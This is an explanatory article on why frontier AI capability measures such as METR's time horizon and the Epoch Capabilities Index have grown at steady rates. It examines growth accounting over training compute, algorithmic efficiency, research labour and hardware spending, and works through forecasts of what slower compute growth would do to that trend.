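# Growth of compute and spending as an explanation of steady AI capability doubling times

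## The capability trends and the inputs behind them

Since about 2019, the best artificial intelligence (AI) models have improved at a fairly regular pace on the measures researchers use to track long-term progress. The length of software task that a leading model can complete doubled roughly every seven months between 2019 and early 2025, and has risen faster since. Developers' spending on computing power ("compute") and research also grew exponentially over the same years, so forecasters want to know how much of the improvement this spending explains, and how progress would change if spending grew more slowly.

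### Exponential growth and doubling time

A quantity grows exponentially when it multiplies by the same factor over equal periods of time, as savings do at a fixed interest rate. On an ordinary chart, it curves upward more and more steeply. On a logarithmic scale, where each step up the axis is the same multiple (1, 10, 100, 1,000), it forms a straight line whose slope is the growth rate.

Doubling time expresses that slope in a form that is easier to picture. It equals ln 2, about 0.693, divided by the continuous growth rate. With a doubling time of 207 days, a quantity doubles 365/207, or about 1.76, times a year, so it grows about 3.4-fold (2^1.76). Halving the doubling time squares the yearly factor, so at 103.5 days the quantity would grow about 11.5-fold a year. Small changes in doubling time compound into large differences within a few years.

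### Time horizon

The 207-day figure comes from METR (Model Evaluation & Threat Research), a nonprofit that tests AI models. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) proposed measuring a model by its time horizon, the time skilled humans need for tasks that the model completes at a stated success rate, normally 50%.

METR's researchers assembled 170 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The shortest take a person about a second, such as picking out which of four files is a shell script. The longest take eight hours or more, such as rewriting a program that tests trading strategies so that it runs thirty times faster. To time the tasks, METR hired professionals with an average of about five years of relevant experience, who made more than 800 attempts over 2,529 hours. A task's length is the geometric mean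 of the times of its successful attempts, though the researchers estimated the lengths of 21 tasks themselves.

Each model then attempted each task about eight times, using software that lets it run commands and see the results. Automatic scoring turned every attempt into a pass or a fail, with the pass mark for graded tasks set at human performance. Finally Kwa and colleagues fitted a curve for each model:

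$$p = \sigma\big(\beta(\ln h - \ln t)\big)$$

Here *p* is the chance of success, *t* is the time the task takes a human, *β* is the steepness of the curve, and σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. When *t* equals *h*, the expression in brackets is zero and *p* is one half, so *h* is the 50% horizon.

The same curve yields horizons for other success rates. Setting *p* to 0.8 gives a task length shorter than *h* by a factor of 4 to the power 1/*β*, so a flatter curve gives a wider gap. Kwa and colleagues found 80% horizons four to six times shorter than 50% horizons, so a model that completes half of all hour-long tasks reaches 80% only on tasks of ten to fifteen minutes. The 80% horizon doubled every 204 days, almost as fast as the 50% horizon. This agreement is weaker support than it looks because, as one of the paper's main authors points out in a note on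 METR's site, a curve with two parameters cannot fit its top and bottom separately. The note adds that better results on the hardest tasks can even lower the estimated 80% horizon.

The 50% horizon rose from two seconds for OpenAI's GPT-2 in 2019 to 110 minutes for its o3 in April 2025. The fitted doubling time over the whole period was 207 days, with a 95% confidence interval of 166 to 240. METR reports in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the page where it updates its estimates, that an exponential fits the original data much better than a straight line or a hyperbola. It sets aside a logistic curve, which eventually levels off, because it has seen no slowdown. But the early part of a logistic curve looks like an exponential, so a good fit to past data does not rule out a later slowdown.

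A two-hour horizon refers to how long tasks take people, not how long a model can work alone. Models usually finish the tasks they can do much faster than people. Horizons also depend on the kind of work, and METR found them to be 40 to 100 times shorter on tasks that require operating a computer by sight. The professionals who were timed were also new to each task. On real problems from METR's own code, contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintained it.

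Long horizons are hard to measure because the method needs tasks that the best models fail. METR (2026) enlarged its suite to 228 tasks in January. Of these, 31 take eight hours or more, but people had timed only 5 of the 31, and the human times for the rest are estimates. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 had a measured horizon of 320 minutes on this suite, with an interval from 170 to 729. In May, METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to its chart, with a notice that values above 16 hours are unreliable with that suite. Errors in the human times add to the uncertainty for the longest horizons. METR (2026) estimated in March that correcting for these errors might reduce the 50% horizons of leading models by about 30%, though it could not rule out any reduction between zero and 60%.

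The 16-hour limit applies to that suite. METR published a new suite in November 2026 in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). The new suite includes tasks far longer than the earlier ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relays a report in *MIT Technology Review*. Models did worse on the suite's tasks that call for judgment. When AI models designed evaluations for METR's staff, the staff found none of them useful.

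Most of these errors affect the level of the trend more than its slope. If every horizon were half as long as measured, the doubling time would be the same. In an example from Kwa and colleagues, the starting point is o1, an OpenAI model with a horizon of 39 minutes, and horizons double every 218 days. A horizon of one working month (167 hours) is then about eight doublings, or 4.8 years, away. If o1's true horizon were half as long, the wait would grow by 0.6 years, whereas a doubling time twice as long would add 4.8 years.

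Errors that grow with task length would bend the trend line, as would uneven steps in difficulty. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, refitted data on 228 tasks and 26 models without assuming that difficulty for AI rises evenly with the logarithm of human time, and found that difficulty barely rises between 2 and 30 minutes. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is thus much easier for a model than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold gains. Leading models crossed the flat stretch in 2023 and 2024, so some of the rise in those years may have required little improvement in capability.

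### The Epoch Capabilities Index

A second measure, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), doesn't use human timings. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI's inputs and results, calculates it by combining 41 benchmarks (standard tests with a numerical score). Single benchmarks are poor for measuring long trends because, as Epoch AI notes, models tend to reach the top of them within one to three years.

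*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) describes how to combine results from different benchmarks on one scale. Its model gives every AI system a capability *C* and every benchmark a difficulty *D* and a slope *α*, and predicts the score as σ(*α*(*C* − *D*)). A system whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. Systems tested on several of the same benchmarks link the easy benchmarks to the hard ones, so the model can compare two systems that have no benchmark in common. The fit does not use release dates or training compute, so a straight trend in capability over time is a result rather than an assumption.

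The formula uses only the difference between *C* and *D*, so adding 50 to every capability and every difficulty would not change any predicted score. The scale therefore has no natural zero, and Epoch AI sets it by assigning 130 to Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 150 to GPT-5. This makes it an interval scale, like temperature in Celsius, where the step from 10 to 20 degrees equals the step from 20 to 30, but 20 degrees is not twice as hot as 10. For the same reason, doubling an ECI score has no meaning, and a steady trend is a constant number of points a year. The best score rose by 24 points from GPT-4 in March 2023 to GPT-5 in August 2025, or about 10 a year on average, although Epoch AI finds that the pace nearly doubled in April 2024.

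When Epoch launched the index, a gain of 5 points roughly matched one doubling of the time horizon, so linear growth in ECI corresponds to exponential growth in the horizon. Ho and colleagues found that their capability scores predicted the logarithm of time horizon well, with an R² of 0.85, where 1 would be a perfect fit. However, a single score doesn't capture differences in performance across tasks. Claude models, for example, did better than predicted on a coding benchmark and worse on one that uses images.

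### The inputs

Developers turn money into capability by buying computing hardware, or time on it, and using it to train models. Price-performance is the computing speed that a dollar of hardware buys, adjusted for inflation. Spending and price-performance largely determine how much training compute a developer can afford, measured as the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used to train one model. Kwa and colleagues estimate that training compute grew at least 10,000-fold between GPT-2 and the leading models of early 2025.

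Algorithmic efficiency is the factor by which better methods and data have cut the training compute needed for a given capability since a base year. Effective compute is training compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency. In a hypothetical year, a developer doubles its spending, a dollar buys 1.4 times the computing speed, and better methods cut the compute needed to a third. Training compute then grows 2.8-fold and effective compute 8.4-fold, or about three doublings.

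The conversion factor is the gain in capability from each doubling of effective compute. For the ECI, it is a number of points. For time horizon, each doubling multiplies the horizon by 2 to the power γ, where γ is the elasticity, or the percentage change in horizon for a one percent change in effective compute.

AI models use compute during both training and inference. In pre-training, a model learns to predict a large body of data, mostly text. Reinforcement learning (RL) comes later in training and rewards the model for successful answers or actions. Inference compute is what the finished model uses each time it works on a task, and it is counted separately from training compute. Kwa and colleagues note that models such as o1 and o3 began to use more compute at inference, so a chart of training compute alone omits some of the compute behind their results.

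A single training run is also only part of what a developer spends on making models. In *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) define R&D compute as the compute used for training and experiments, excluding the compute used to serve users. Researchers use experiments to find better methods, so compute may raise capability both through larger training runs and through the algorithmic efficiency that experiments yield. Much of the disagreement over what explains the trend is about how strong the second effect is.

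### The question and the main answers

If each doubling of effective compute multiplies the time horizon by the same factor, and effective compute doubles at regular intervals, then the horizon will also double at regular intervals. In that case, the trend is steady because its inputs grow steadily, and it will stay steady only as long as they keep growing at the same rate. Spending on AI is growing much faster than the economy, which cannot continue indefinitely.

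One explanation is that compute drives the trend. Whitfill and colleagues infer from this that halving the growth rate of R&D compute would halve the growth rate of time horizon. They assume that experimental compute, rather than researchers' work, limits algorithmic progress, and they call this assumption contestable.

Another explanation is that better methods and data drive the trend partly independently of compute, so that slower compute growth would slow progress less than proportionally. The most recent evidence comes from a METR review of Anthropic's internal data, which Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) summarises. METR judged that by October 2026 Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, and METR was confident that faster compute growth was not the cause. The true factor could be anywhere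 from 1.3 to 3, and Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR considered most useful. The finding also concerns an acceleration while compute kept growing, so it does not establish what would happen if compute growth fell.

Another explanation is that a succession of new methods keeps the trend line straight. Each method improves slowly, then quickly, then levels off in an S-curve, and the next one takes over before progress stalls. The obvious recent example is reasoning models, which work through a problem in steps before they answer. Ho and colleagues note that every model to advance the frontier after October 2024 was a reasoning model. In their data, though, extending the September 2024 trend would have slightly underestimated capabilities over the following year, so reasoning models seem to have steepened the line as well as prolonged it.

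## Growth accounting: when steady inputs give a steady doubling time

Economists use growth accounting to divide the growth of output among the inputs that produce it, such as labour and machinery. They call the growth that the measured inputs don't explain the Solow residual, after the economist Robert Solow, and attribute it to better methods. The same accounting works for AI, with time horizon as the output and training compute as the measured input. *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (2025), an experiment on consulting, data analysis and management tasks, describes algorithmic progress as "effectively the Solow residual of AI production".

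### From effective compute to time horizon

Let *Y* be the time horizon, *C* training compute and *A* algorithmic efficiency, so that effective compute is *AC*. The accounting starts from the assumption that the horizon depends on effective compute and nothing else:

$$Y = F(AC)$$

*F* can be any smooth function. Two models with equal effective compute then have equal horizons, even if one came from a large training run with old methods and the other from a small run with new ones.

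Write *g* for a continuous growth rate, which is the natural logarithm of the yearly growth factor. Training compute that grows 4.17-fold a year has a growth rate of ln 4.17, or 1.43. Because logarithms turn products into sums, effective compute grows at the rate *g<sub>C</sub>* + *g<sub>A</sub>*. The chain rule then gives the growth rate of the horizon:

$$g_Y = \frac{d\ln F}{d\ln(AC)} \cdot \frac{d\ln(AC)}{dt} = \gamma\,(g_C + g_A)$$

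Here γ is the elasticity of the horizon with respect to effective compute. Dividing ln 2 by *g<sub>Y</sub>* gives the doubling time:

$$T = \frac{\ln 2}{\gamma\,(g_C + g_A)}$$

The formula holds at every moment, whatever shape *F* has. If γ is constant, *F* is a power law, so the horizon is proportional to effective compute raised to the power γ. Steady growth in both inputs then gives a steady doubling time. But the doubling time can also stay steady while γ and the growth rates change, as long as the product of γ and the summed growth rates stays constant.

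### What makes training compute grow

Training compute is itself a product of four quantities:

$$C = S \times P \times s \times D$$

*S* is the money a developer has invested in computing hardware, *P* is price-performance, *s* is the share of the hardware used for the run, and *D* is the length of the run. Their growth rates add up to *g<sub>C</sub>*. A fifth quantity, the fraction of the chips' theoretical speed that a run achieves, has changed little.

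Developers seldom publish *S* or *s*, so Epoch AI splits the growth in training compute into factors it can observe. It used 63 models released since 2018, each among the ten largest by training compute when it came out. Chip speed grew 1.41x a year, the number of chips 1.69x and the length of training runs 1.53x. Their product is about 3.6x a year, a little below Epoch AI's direct estimate of 4.17x for training compute. The two differ because many models are missing some of the figures.

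The computing speed behind a training run grows 2.4x a year through faster chips and more of them. Epoch AI estimates that price-performance improves 1.35x a year, which implies that the dollar value of the hardware used in each run grows about 1.8x a year. By this rough estimate, which combines different samples, higher spending on hardware accounts for about 44% of the growth in training compute (measured in logarithms), longer runs for 33% and cheaper computing for 23%.

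Some of these terms cannot grow indefinitely. A developer can't keep lengthening its runs, because a competitor that starts later can use better chips and methods. Epoch AI estimates that runs longer than about nine months are not worthwhile, and expects the largest ones to reach that length around 2027. The share *s* cannot exceed one. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026), a study of how AI might speed up its own development, cites an estimate that final training runs took only about 10% of OpenAI's R&D compute in 2024. OpenAI could have made a one-time increase in *s* of up to tenfold, but only by giving up experiments. If run length and share stop rising and spending levels off, training compute grows only as fast as price-performance, at about 1.35x a year.

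### Why algorithms improve

So far *A* is just a number that goes up. To forecast what happens when compute slows, one needs a theory of why it goes up, and Whitfill and colleagues take theirs from the economics of innovation:

$$\frac{dA}{dt} \propto A^{1-\beta} E^{\lambda}, \qquad \lambda, \beta > 0$$

*E* is experimental compute, the part of R&D compute that researchers use to try out ideas. A larger λ means that extra experiments speed up progress more. A larger β means that ideas get harder to find more quickly as algorithms improve. Dividing both sides by *A* gives the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency:

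$$g_A \propto A^{-\beta} E^{\lambda}$$

With experimental compute fixed, every improvement in *A* lowers this growth rate. Growth in *E* pushes it back up. Taking logarithms and differentiating shows that *g<sub>A</sub>* changes at the proportional rate λ*g<sub>E</sub>* − β*g<sub>A</sub>*. Algorithmic progress therefore slows down when it runs above (λ/β)*g<sub>E</sub>* and speeds up when it runs below, so it settles at

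$$g_A = \frac{\lambda}{\beta}\, g_E$$

In this steady state, each doubling of experimental compute multiplies algorithmic efficiency by 2 to the power λ/β. So steady growth in experimental compute yields steady growth in *A*, even though ideas keep getting harder to find.

Whitfill and colleagues treat the adjustment to a new steady state as quick, with a half-life of months. This is consistent with the equation for moderate values of λ. If λ is 1 and growth in experimental compute drops from 4.17x to 1.4x a year, half of the resulting fall in *g<sub>A</sub>* takes about eight months. If λ is 0.5, it takes twice as long, so a slowdown in compute growth could take more than a year to show up in algorithmic progress.

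Substituting the steady state into the decomposition gives *g<sub>Y</sub>* = γ(*g<sub>C</sub>* + (λ/β)*g<sub>E</sub>*). If training and experiments each take a constant share of R&D compute, both grow at the same rate as the total, *E* + *C*, and the result simplifies to

$$g_Y = \gamma\left(1 + \frac{\lambda}{\beta}\right) g_{E+C}$$

Horizon growth is thus proportional to growth in R&D compute. In the brackets, the 1 stands for the effect of larger training runs and λ/β for the effect of better algorithms. In OpenAI's data for 2018 to 2025, horizon and R&D compute rose at nearly the same rate, which would put γ(1 + λ/β) close to 1, though the theory doesn't require that value.

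Whitfill and colleagues use the same equation to argue that γ has been constant. Solving for γ gives

$$\gamma = \frac{g_Y}{(1 + \lambda/\beta)\, g_{E+C}}$$

The horizon has grown at a constant rate and so, as far as the data show, has R&D compute. Since λ and β are constants by assumption, γ must also be constant, and *F* must be a power law over the range of effective compute that developers covered between 2019 and 2025. The two constant growth rates would not establish this without the ideas equation, which fixes the growth of *A*. Otherwise, γ could have fallen while algorithmic progress sped up. Whitfill and colleagues also compared models of different sizes built with the same methods. For these models, a constant γ predicts a straight line between log horizon and log compute, and they found a roughly straight one. They note that this result would fit any theory with a constant γ,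 not just theirs.

The assumption of constant shares matters too. Whitfill and colleagues show that the proportional result holds without it if developers already divide compute so that the ratio of experiments to training equals λ/β, which they consider plausible. That is hard to reconcile with the 10% figure for final runs, which implies a ratio of nine, whereas elsewhere they use a λ/β of about 0.95. The result therefore depends on training and experimental compute growing at similar rates.

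### Adding researchers

Experiments also need people to design them. In an appendix, Whitfill and colleagues replace *E* in the ideas equation with a combination of experimental compute and research labour *L*, in the form *E*<sup>1−α</sup>*L*<sup>α</sup>. Algorithmic progress then depends on a weighted average of the two growth rates:

$$g_A = \frac{\lambda}{\beta}\big((1-\alpha)\,g_E + \alpha\, g_L\big)$$

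They set α at 0.67 and λ/β at 0.95, and use growth in OpenAI's staff of 1.6x a year. If hiring continues unchanged, halving the growth of compute then cuts horizon growth by about 45%, instead of 50%. The difference is small because staff has grown much more slowly than compute, so it contributes little of the total growth. If a company slows its hiring along with its chip purchases, the cut returns to about 50%.

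The parameters come from *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (Ho and Whitfill, 2025), which uses 0.67 as the weight on compute, but the appendix applies it to labour. With training compute growing 4.17x a year, the cut is about 43% if labour has the 0.67 weight and 47% if compute does, so the mix-up has little effect on this result. Both versions assume that compute and labour can partly replace each other at a constant rate, which nobody has verified for AI research.

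### A worked example

With numbers in the formula, the size of the disagreement becomes clear. From their comparison of models built with the same methods, Whitfill and colleagues estimate γ at 0.454, so a doubling of effective compute lengthens the horizon by about 37%. They put algorithmic progress at 3.5x a year. With training compute growing 4.17x a year, the doubling time is

$$T = \frac{0.693}{0.454 \times (1.43 + 1.25)} = 0.57 \text{ years, or } 6.8 \text{ months}$$

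That almost exactly matches METR's seven months, but the match doesn't test the theory, because Whitfill and colleagues obtained the 3.5x as a residual, by solving this same formula for *g<sub>A</sub>* using the observed growth of the horizon. Its 95% interval runs from about 2x to 37x a year. Epoch AI's figure of 3x is a better check because it does not depend on time horizons, and it gives 7.3 months. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) multiplies growth in hardware, investment and algorithms and conservatively puts growth in effective compute at 10x a year, which gives eight months with the same γ.

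If growth in training compute falls to 1.4x a year, roughly the pace that improvements in price-performance alone would sustain, the outcome depends on algorithmic progress.

| Case | Growth in training compute | Growth in algorithmic efficiency | Growth in effective compute | Doubling time of horizon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recent trend | 4.17x a year | 3.5x a year | 14.6x a year | 6.8 months |
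| Compute slows, algorithms keep their pace | 1.4x a year | 3.5x a year | 4.9x a year | 11.5 months |
| Compute slows, algorithms slow in proportion | 1.4x a year | 1.34x a year | 1.9x a year | 29 months |

Over five years, a two-hour horizon would grow to about 74 hours if algorithmic progress kept its pace, and to about eight hours if it slowed in proportion. Adding researchers to the ideas equation narrows the gap only slightly. With staff still growing 1.6x a year, the doubling time after the slowdown would be a little over two years.

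Both slow cases use the same γ and the same fall in compute. They differ only in whether they assume that algorithmic progress depends on compute, which is disputed.

### Inputs that rise together

The historical trend cannot settle this dispute. Algorithmic efficiency could have grown 3.5x a year either because researchers had a steady supply of ideas, regardless of what developers spent, or entirely because of experimental compute. Both explanations imply the same trend as long as compute grows at a constant rate, and they differ only when that rate changes.

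Regressing the horizons of successive leading models on their training compute, both on logarithmic scales, would overstate the effect of compute. With the numbers above, the slope would be about 0.85, nearly twice the γ of 0.454, because algorithms improved over the same period and the regression attributes their contribution to compute. The fit would look excellent, as it does for almost any two series that both grow exponentially. Using 0.85 to forecast a slowdown would assume, without evidence, that algorithmic progress slows in step with compute.

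Researchers have the same trouble with the inputs to algorithmic progress. Cunningham and colleagues measure growth in research effort as an average of the growth in staff, experimental compute and the compute that runs AI research assistants, weighted by how much developers spend on each. They put growth in both staff and experimental compute at about 3x a year, and they also use 3x for algorithmic efficiency. Because the two input growth rates are equal, their average is the same whatever the weights, and the ratio of algorithmic growth to research growth is 1. That ratio is useful while everything keeps tripling, but it can't be used to predict what happens when growth in compute slows and growth in staff does not.

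The decomposition could also fail at an earlier step, because *Y* = *F*(*AC*) assumes that a better method saves the same fraction of compute in small and large runs. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) attributes 88% of the pre-training efficiency gains it measures (in logarithms) to changes whose benefit depends on scale. If that holds for leading models, *A* rises partly because *C* rises, and growth accounting credits algorithms with some progress that would disappear without larger runs. Cunningham and colleagues raise the same concern about their own estimates, since a scaling study measures the return to compute but gives little information about the return to algorithms when compute and algorithms do not simply multiply.

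To separate the effects of compute and labour, researchers need cases in which one changes without the other. Cunningham and colleagues report that an attempt to use changes in the relative price of the two was inconclusive. Ho and Whitfill suggest giving research teams randomly chosen compute budgets and comparing how many improvements they find. This would directly test the link between compute and research progress, though a method that works in a small experiment may fail in a large training run, and only a few companies can afford to check. As a cheaper substitute, Cunningham and colleagues propose asking research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both.

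### Changes that cancel out

The line can also stay straight while its components change. Suppose γ falls from 0.5 to 0.4 because longer tasks need disproportionately more compute, while growth in effective compute rises from 11x to 20x a year. The horizon keeps doubling every seven months. Anyone who inferred constant returns from the straight line would overestimate the gain from the next doubling of compute.

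This is hard to rule out for recent years because nobody has a good year-by-year series for algorithmic efficiency. Ho and Whitfill had only an average growth rate, so they assumed a constant one, and they describe the evidence for that as quite weak. They add that reasoning models may have marked an acceleration. The argument for a constant γ depends on algorithmic growth having been steady, which is an assumption in the ideas equation.

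Cancellation could also mislead forecasters in the other direction. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), a forecast of when AI will automate its own development, describes how slower growth in compute and staff would slow the horizon's growth, and how that growth would speed up if AI systems took over research work or if each further doubling of the horizon became easier. If these changes happened together, the horizon could stay on trend while compute growth fell, and observers might wrongly conclude that compute had never mattered much.

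### Progress from software alone

In Whitfill and colleagues' ideas equation, *g<sub>A</sub>* falls towards zero if *E* stops growing, no matter how many researchers a company has or how capable its AI systems become. The equation therefore excludes self-sustaining software progress, in which better AI does better research and produces still better AI on the same chips. Whitfill and colleagues say their model applies only until such a process begins.

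The version with researchers gives the labour needed to make up for scarce compute. Suppose again that growth in experimental compute falls from 4.17x to 1.4x a year. To keep algorithms improving at the old pace, research labour would have to grow about fifteenfold a year if compute has the weight of 0.67, or 2.7-fold if labour does. Here the mix-up over the weight makes a large difference. No company could hire people at the higher rate for long, but AI systems might supply the labour. Cunningham and colleagues quote a July 2026 report from OpenAI that the share of its research compute devoted to internal coding assistance had grown 100-fold in six months. The starting share is unknown and was probably small, and more coding does not translate directly into more research.

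Whether labour can replace experiments depends on how much a shortage of one limits what the other can contribute. Davidson (2025), in *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?*, uses a formula in which the two are moderately hard to substitute. Under this formula, an unlimited supply of superhuman AI researchers working with today's compute would speed up software progress by at most about 30-fold. This ceiling would stop progress from accelerating forever, but algorithms could still improve far faster than they do now with no growth in compute. That outcome is very different from the proportional slowdown in the worked example.

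*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) starts from the same kind of ideas equation but counts AI systems as part of the research workforce. In its model, progress sustains itself with fixed compute and staff only if AI learns new research tasks quickly enough and runs more efficiently on the tasks it can already do. Each condition requires a return above 1, meaning that a doubling of cumulative research more than doubles the gain. The paper estimates returns of 3.45 for learning new tasks and 1.07 (interval 0.45 to 2.52) for efficiency. Progress sustained itself in 49% of the simulations.

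In estimating even odds of an acceleration, Tadepalli counts only the compute that runs AI researchers and leaves out any shortage of compute for experiments or training. The horizon model by Whitfill and colleagues treats experimental compute as the only constraint and leaves out AI researchers. The model's proportional slowdown and Tadepalli's even odds follow largely from these choices, so neither result is evidence against the other.

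Cunningham and colleagues include both and find that the feedback is probably still too weak to sustain itself. They estimate that each one-point gain in ECI would have to raise the productivity of AI research by at least 15%, but that the increase has been about 9% per point since coding agents arrived. They call the calculation rough, partly because it relies on reported gains in engineers' productivity, and they see signs that the effect is growing. If it reaches the threshold, algorithmic progress will speed up even with constant compute, and the steady state behind the proportional rule will no longer apply.

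## How fast compute, spending and hardware have grown

Training compute for the largest AI models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. The cost and power draw of the leading computing clusters have grown more slowly, roughly doubling each year, and computing speed per dollar has risen by only a third to a half a year. Most of these figures come from Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), a page of regularly updated estimates, and from a dataset of about 500 clusters that Pilz, Sanders and colleagues (2025) describe in *Trends in AI Supercomputers*.

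| Quantity | Period | Growth per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute of the largest language models | since 2020 | 5x | 5 months |
| OpenAI's total computing power | end of 2023 to end of 2025 | 4.1x | 6 months |
| Speed of the leading company-owned clusters | 2019 to March 2025 | 2.7x | 8 months |
| Computing power of AI chips sold each quarter | since 2024 | 2.5x | 9 months |
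| OpenAI's spending on compute | mid-2024 to mid-2025 | 2.2x | 11 months |
| Power draw of the leading clusters | 2019 to March 2025 | 2.0x | 12 months |
| Hardware cost of the leading clusters | 2019 to March 2025 | 1.9x | 13 months |
| Price-performance of AI chips | 2023 to 2025 | 1.49x | 21 months |

### The largest training runs

Developers of closed models rarely publish their training compute, so researchers have to estimate it. One way is to multiply the number of chips by their peak speed, the fraction of that speed the run achieved, and the length of the run. For GPT-4.5, which OpenAI released in early 2025, Epoch AI estimates that the cluster had 40,000 to 100,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips and that the run lasted 90 to 165 days. An H100 can perform about 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second in 16-bit arithmetic. If the run achieved 40% of that speed, the average that Pilz and colleagues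 assume, it used between 1.2 × 10<sup>26</sup> and 5.6 × 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP. The top of this range is more than four times the bottom, a difference equal to nearly a year's growth on the trend.

Errors of this size matter less for a trend across many models, as long as they don't grow or shrink over time. Epoch AI fits its trend to models that were among the five largest by training compute when they came out. The 90% confidence interval for the growth rate runs from 4x to 6x a year. Pilz and colleagues cite an older estimate of 4.2x for 2018 to 2024, with an interval from 3.6x to 4.9x. The two intervals overlap, so Epoch AI's higher figure is weak evidence that growth has sped up.

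The largest models are not always the best. According to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025), most leading models released in the two and a half years after GPT-4 used less than three times its training compute. That is growth of at most about 1.55x a year. Meta's Llama 4 Behemoth was larger, but it did not clearly outperform competitors' best models.

GPT-5 probably used less training compute than GPT-4.5, even though it did better on many useful tasks, such as coding. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI focused on the later stages of training, including RL, and applied them to a smaller model because it lacked the time and experimental compute to do the same with one as large as GPT-4.5.

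### Clusters and developers

Pilz and colleagues collected their data from company announcements, public rankings and other open sources. They estimate that it covers only 10–20% of the world's AI computing capacity. They calculated trends from the 57 systems that were among the world's ten fastest when they began operating. The speed of these systems grew 2.5x a year, as the number of chips and the speed of each chip both grew 1.6x a year. The speed of company-owned systems grew 2.7x a year, compared with 1.9x for those owned by governments and universities.

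The leading cluster in March 2025, xAI's Colossus, had 200,000 chips, cost about $7 billion and drew about 300 megawatts. Where owners had not published a price, Pilz and colleagues estimated it from the number and type of chips, and they expect 90% of their estimates to be within a factor of three of the true cost. Clusters performed 1.34 times as many operations per watt each year, almost entirely because of better chips, so their power use grew more slowly than their speed.

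Growth at the largest sites has been somewhat faster since then. Epoch AI finds that the record for computing capacity at a single data centre has grown 3.3x a year since August 2024, doubling every seven months. The record for power capacity has doubled every ten months. Each trend is based on a few record holders over about two years, so one early or late opening could noticeably change the rate. SpaceXAI's Colossus 2, the largest known site in November 2026, has the computing power of about 1.5 million H100s.

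A developer's total compute includes many such sites, and OpenAI and Anthropic rent most of theirs. OpenAI is the only leading developer to have disclosed its power capacity over several years. It reported 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023, 0.6 a year later and 1.9 at the end of 2025. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) converts these figures to about 103,000, 386,000 and 1.7 million H100-equivalents, a 17-fold rise in two years. The conversion depends on assumptions about which chips OpenAI used, and the 90% interval for the last figure is about 1.25 to 2.2 million.

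The table's much lower figure for OpenAI, 2.2x a year, measures growth in spending rather than computing power. Epoch AI derived it from spending of about $6 billion in mid-2024 and $13 billion in mid-2025. With price-performance improving 1.49x a year, that increase would buy about 3.3 times as much computing power. The rest of the gap may come from the different dates and from OpenAI's switch to newer chips, which made up most of its capacity by the end of 2025.

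Spending rose steeply again in 2026. OpenAI's president testified that the company would spend $50 billion on compute that year, about three times as much as in 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). Anthropic was reportedly set to double its compute spending from about $3 billion in the first quarter to $6 billion in the second.

### Price-performance and the stock of chips

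The older estimate of growth in price-performance, 1.35x a year, has a 90% interval from 1.25x to 1.47x. Epoch AI has since measured price-performance using the chips that companies bought between 2023 and 2025. It divided the total computing power of the chips sold each quarter by their inflation-adjusted price, and found that price-performance improved by an average of 1.49x a year, with an interval from 1.36x to 1.66x.

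This improvement was uneven. From the start of 2023 to mid-2024, price-performance rose only 6% a year, and then it roughly doubled in a year as buyers moved to Nvidia's Blackwell chips. Twelve quarters of data with one big change of chip generation are a weak basis for estimating a long-run rate. The data also use peak speeds and purchase prices, whereas OpenAI and Anthropic mostly rent their chips. Rental prices per chip-hour rose about 30% in early 2026 because supply was tight, so developers signing new contracts may have gained much less than the purchase figures suggest.

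By the end of 2025, manufacturers had sold AI chips with the combined computing power of about 20 million H100s, three times as much as a year earlier. Chips take time to install, so about 16 million H100-equivalents were in operation if installation takes one quarter, or about 12 million if it takes two.

The computing power of new chips sold each quarter has grown 2.5x a year since 2024. This roughly matches the growth in spending and price-performance, since the largest cloud companies have raised their capital expenditure by about 70% a year and price-performance has improved by 49% a year (1.7 × 1.49 ≈ 2.5). Sales grew about sixfold in 2023, when demand surged after the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4. Epoch AI sees some signs that growth has slowed further since 2024, but they are not statistically significant and may only reflect a lull before Nvidia's next generation of chips.

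OpenAI and Anthropic could grow faster than this because they started with a small share of the total. Together they probably used 15–20% of the world's operating AI compute at the end of 2025. The five best-resourced developers (those two, SpaceXAI, and the AI laboratories of Google and Meta) probably used less than half. Much of the rest ran recommendation systems, smaller companies' models, and AI for images, biology or robotics.

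### How developers divide their compute

Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent about $7 billion on compute in 2024, of which about $5 billion went to R&D and $2 billion to inference. Epoch also added up the cost of the final training runs for models that OpenAI released or announced from the second quarter of 2024 to the first quarter of 2025, including GPT-4.5 and GPT-4o. These runs cost roughly $500 million, or a tenth of the R&D spending.

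Most of OpenAI's compute in 2024 therefore went to experiments and other research, such as testing methods at small scale, generating training data and training models it never released. The totals come from documents OpenAI showed to investors in September 2024, so they include projections for the last quarter. Epoch AI also had to guess how OpenAI spread part of its research costs over several years. Neither problem is likely to be large enough that final training runs actually used more compute than the other research.

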